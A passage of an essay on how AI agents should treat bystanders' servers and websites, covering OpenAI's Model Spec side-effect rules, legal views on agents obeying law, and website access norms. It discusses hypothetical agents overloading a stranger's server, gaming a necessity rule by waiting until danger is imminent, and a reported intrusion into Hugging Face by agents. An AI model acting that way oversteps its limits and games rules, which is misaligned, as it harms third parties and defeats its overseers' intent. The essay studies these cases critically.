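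The more specific rule is about side effects. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) presented controlling side effects as one way to reduce the damage when a model understood its task but made a mistake. Overloading the server would not be a mistake in this sense, because the agent would do it knowingly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that OpenAI has moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, where only OpenAI can change it, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the move made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

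The change makes sense for side effects on the user, who can decide that he does not mind an agent cluttering his own folders. But it is odd to let him waive protection for somebody else's server, just as it would be odd to let Hal, the diabetic, give himself permission to take Carla's insulin.

Other parts of the Spec limit what the user can authorise. The firm boundaries are still in place, and OpenAI has now made lawbreaking a more prominent concern in its root-level rules. Deliberately knocking a server offline is probably illegal in many countries, so a user could not approve it. A model also may not get around a restriction by delegating, which should stop an agent from having ten other agents send the files. The user's power to override matters most where the burden is lawful, for example if the agent only slows the server for everyone else.

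Whether the disk is failing or a deadline is near, then, a model should look for a less harmful method, tell the user what would happen to the server and ask what to do. Weighing the foreseeable harm against the user's purpose gives a much stronger case for going ahead when the disk is failing, but the rule on side effects does not itself distinguish a danger from a deadline.

The rule on communicating side effects seems to call for notice to the user. Neither that rule nor the two values just described requires anyone to tell the stranger why his server failed, or to pay him. Sending him a message would take the agent almost no effort, and without it he may spend a day looking for a fault in his own equipment.

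OpenAI's Model Spec is closest to the obedience rule, limited by the law and OpenAI's boundaries. This is a respectable position, and human employees work under a similar rule. It leaves bystanders unprotected mainly where the law is unclear or slow, which may be common for agents that work online.

Another new rule does belong to the root level. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule covers only side effects. The rule is useful for bystanders because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may do things to a real server that it would otherwise refuse to do. It might not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because many of the agents involved knew their target was real.

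OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

### Could an agent just obey the law?

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that Claude's constitution does not make obeying the law an absolute requirement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every model's constitution could in principle open with a section that takes precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could be the law.

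It would help with the deadline, but it would not settle the case of the failing disk, because the law of necessity itself permits acts that are normally unlawful. The answer also depends on where the server is. Its owner may get no compensation in England, but in Minnesota he could cite *Vincent* to support a claim.

An agent can also follow the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose. Kolt contrasts the "bad man" described by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks the law, with people described by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who use the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. An agent like Holmes's bad man could wait until the disk was about to fail, so that the danger counted as imminent under the necessity rule, and then overload the server. An agent like the people Hart described would have made a backup a week earlier,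 but Kolt thinks it is an open question whether anyone can build one.

Even perfect obedience might not prevent harm. Kolt argues that advanced agents, perhaps billions of them, may rapidly make small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive".

Suppose a small museum's website has 5,000 visitors a day who each load ten pages, for a total of 50,000. Then half the visitors start sending agents instead. Some website operators say an agent answering a single question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. At that rate, each agent loads 200 pages, the daily total rises to 525,000, and the site keeps crashing. No single agent has done anything a court would notice, because without it the museum would still have had 524,800 page loads.

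None of the candidate rules handles this well if each agent considers only its own visit. The net-benefit rule would allow every visit, because the user gains something and the extra load is tiny. The necessity-and-pay rule would forbid every visit if such a small load counted as a burden, and otherwise would not apply at all. An agent could ask what would happen if every agent behaved as it does, and load fewer pages. But it may not know how many other agents there are, and its restraint won't help its user if the others don't cut back too.

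Kolt also acknowledges that companies and governments have superhuman powers, and that human law has for centuries dealt with the harm they do, though with a "mixed" record. No single car's exhaust ruins a city's air, but governments set standards for all cars instead of asking each driver to weigh the effects of each trip. The equivalent for agents would be a limit set by the website or by the companies that supply the agents.

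The museum could also charge agents a hundredth of a cent per page. The 500,000 pages would then bring in $50 a day towards a bigger server. This resembles the take-and-pay rule, except that the museum sets the price and can refuse to sell.

### What a website may refuse

Many website owners also protect themselves by blocking agents altogether. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, think that owners often go too far. In their view, a person who is entitled to use a site should normally be allowed to use it through an agent, just as he may choose his own browser.

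They argue that a site may restrict users' agents only in proportion to concrete risks, shown by past incidents or safety tests. The restriction must actually serve its stated purpose, be the mildest measure that would work, and do no more harm than good. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy are good reasons for a restriction, but protecting the site from competitors and speculative worries about what agents might do are not.

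The museum could therefore limit each agent to 20 pages a day, which would cut its daily total to 75,000, but it should not ban agents if that limit keeps the site running. The limit on the stranger's file-transfer server is just as legitimate, so an agent may exceed it only in a real emergency.

American courts have similarly looked for actual harm. Pattison and colleagues describe a case from 2000 in which a court stopped a company from collecting eBay's auction listings with a program that produced about 1.5 per cent of the site's daily traffic. That share may seem small, but 67 such programs would have produced as much traffic as the site's daily total. In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because the messages had not damaged or impaired its computers.

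However, the principle reverses the usual burden of proof. A person who breaks into a cabin has to show that he needed to, and the owner does not have to justify the lock. Pattison and colleagues would make a website's owner justify keeping an agent out. Their argument is persuasive when a large platform has already let the user in and wants to exclude rival agents. It is weaker when the owner runs a small server as a hobby, has little power over anybody and may not have time to collect evidence of concrete risks.

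A court hearing Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on users' behalf, seems to be moving the other way. Pattison and colleagues read its preliminary order as the start of a test that requires permission from both the user and the platform. That test is close to the consent-only rule, and under it even the user with the failing disk would have to ask first.

In return for access, Pattison and colleagues would require agents to identify themselves and, in most cases, the people they act for. Riedl and Desai note that agency law likewise encourages agents to disclose their principals, so that liability falls on the right person. Disclosure would help the owner of the crashed server more than a general instruction to be careful, because he would know whom to ask for the $400. Hugging Face had to wait several days to learn whose agents had broken in.
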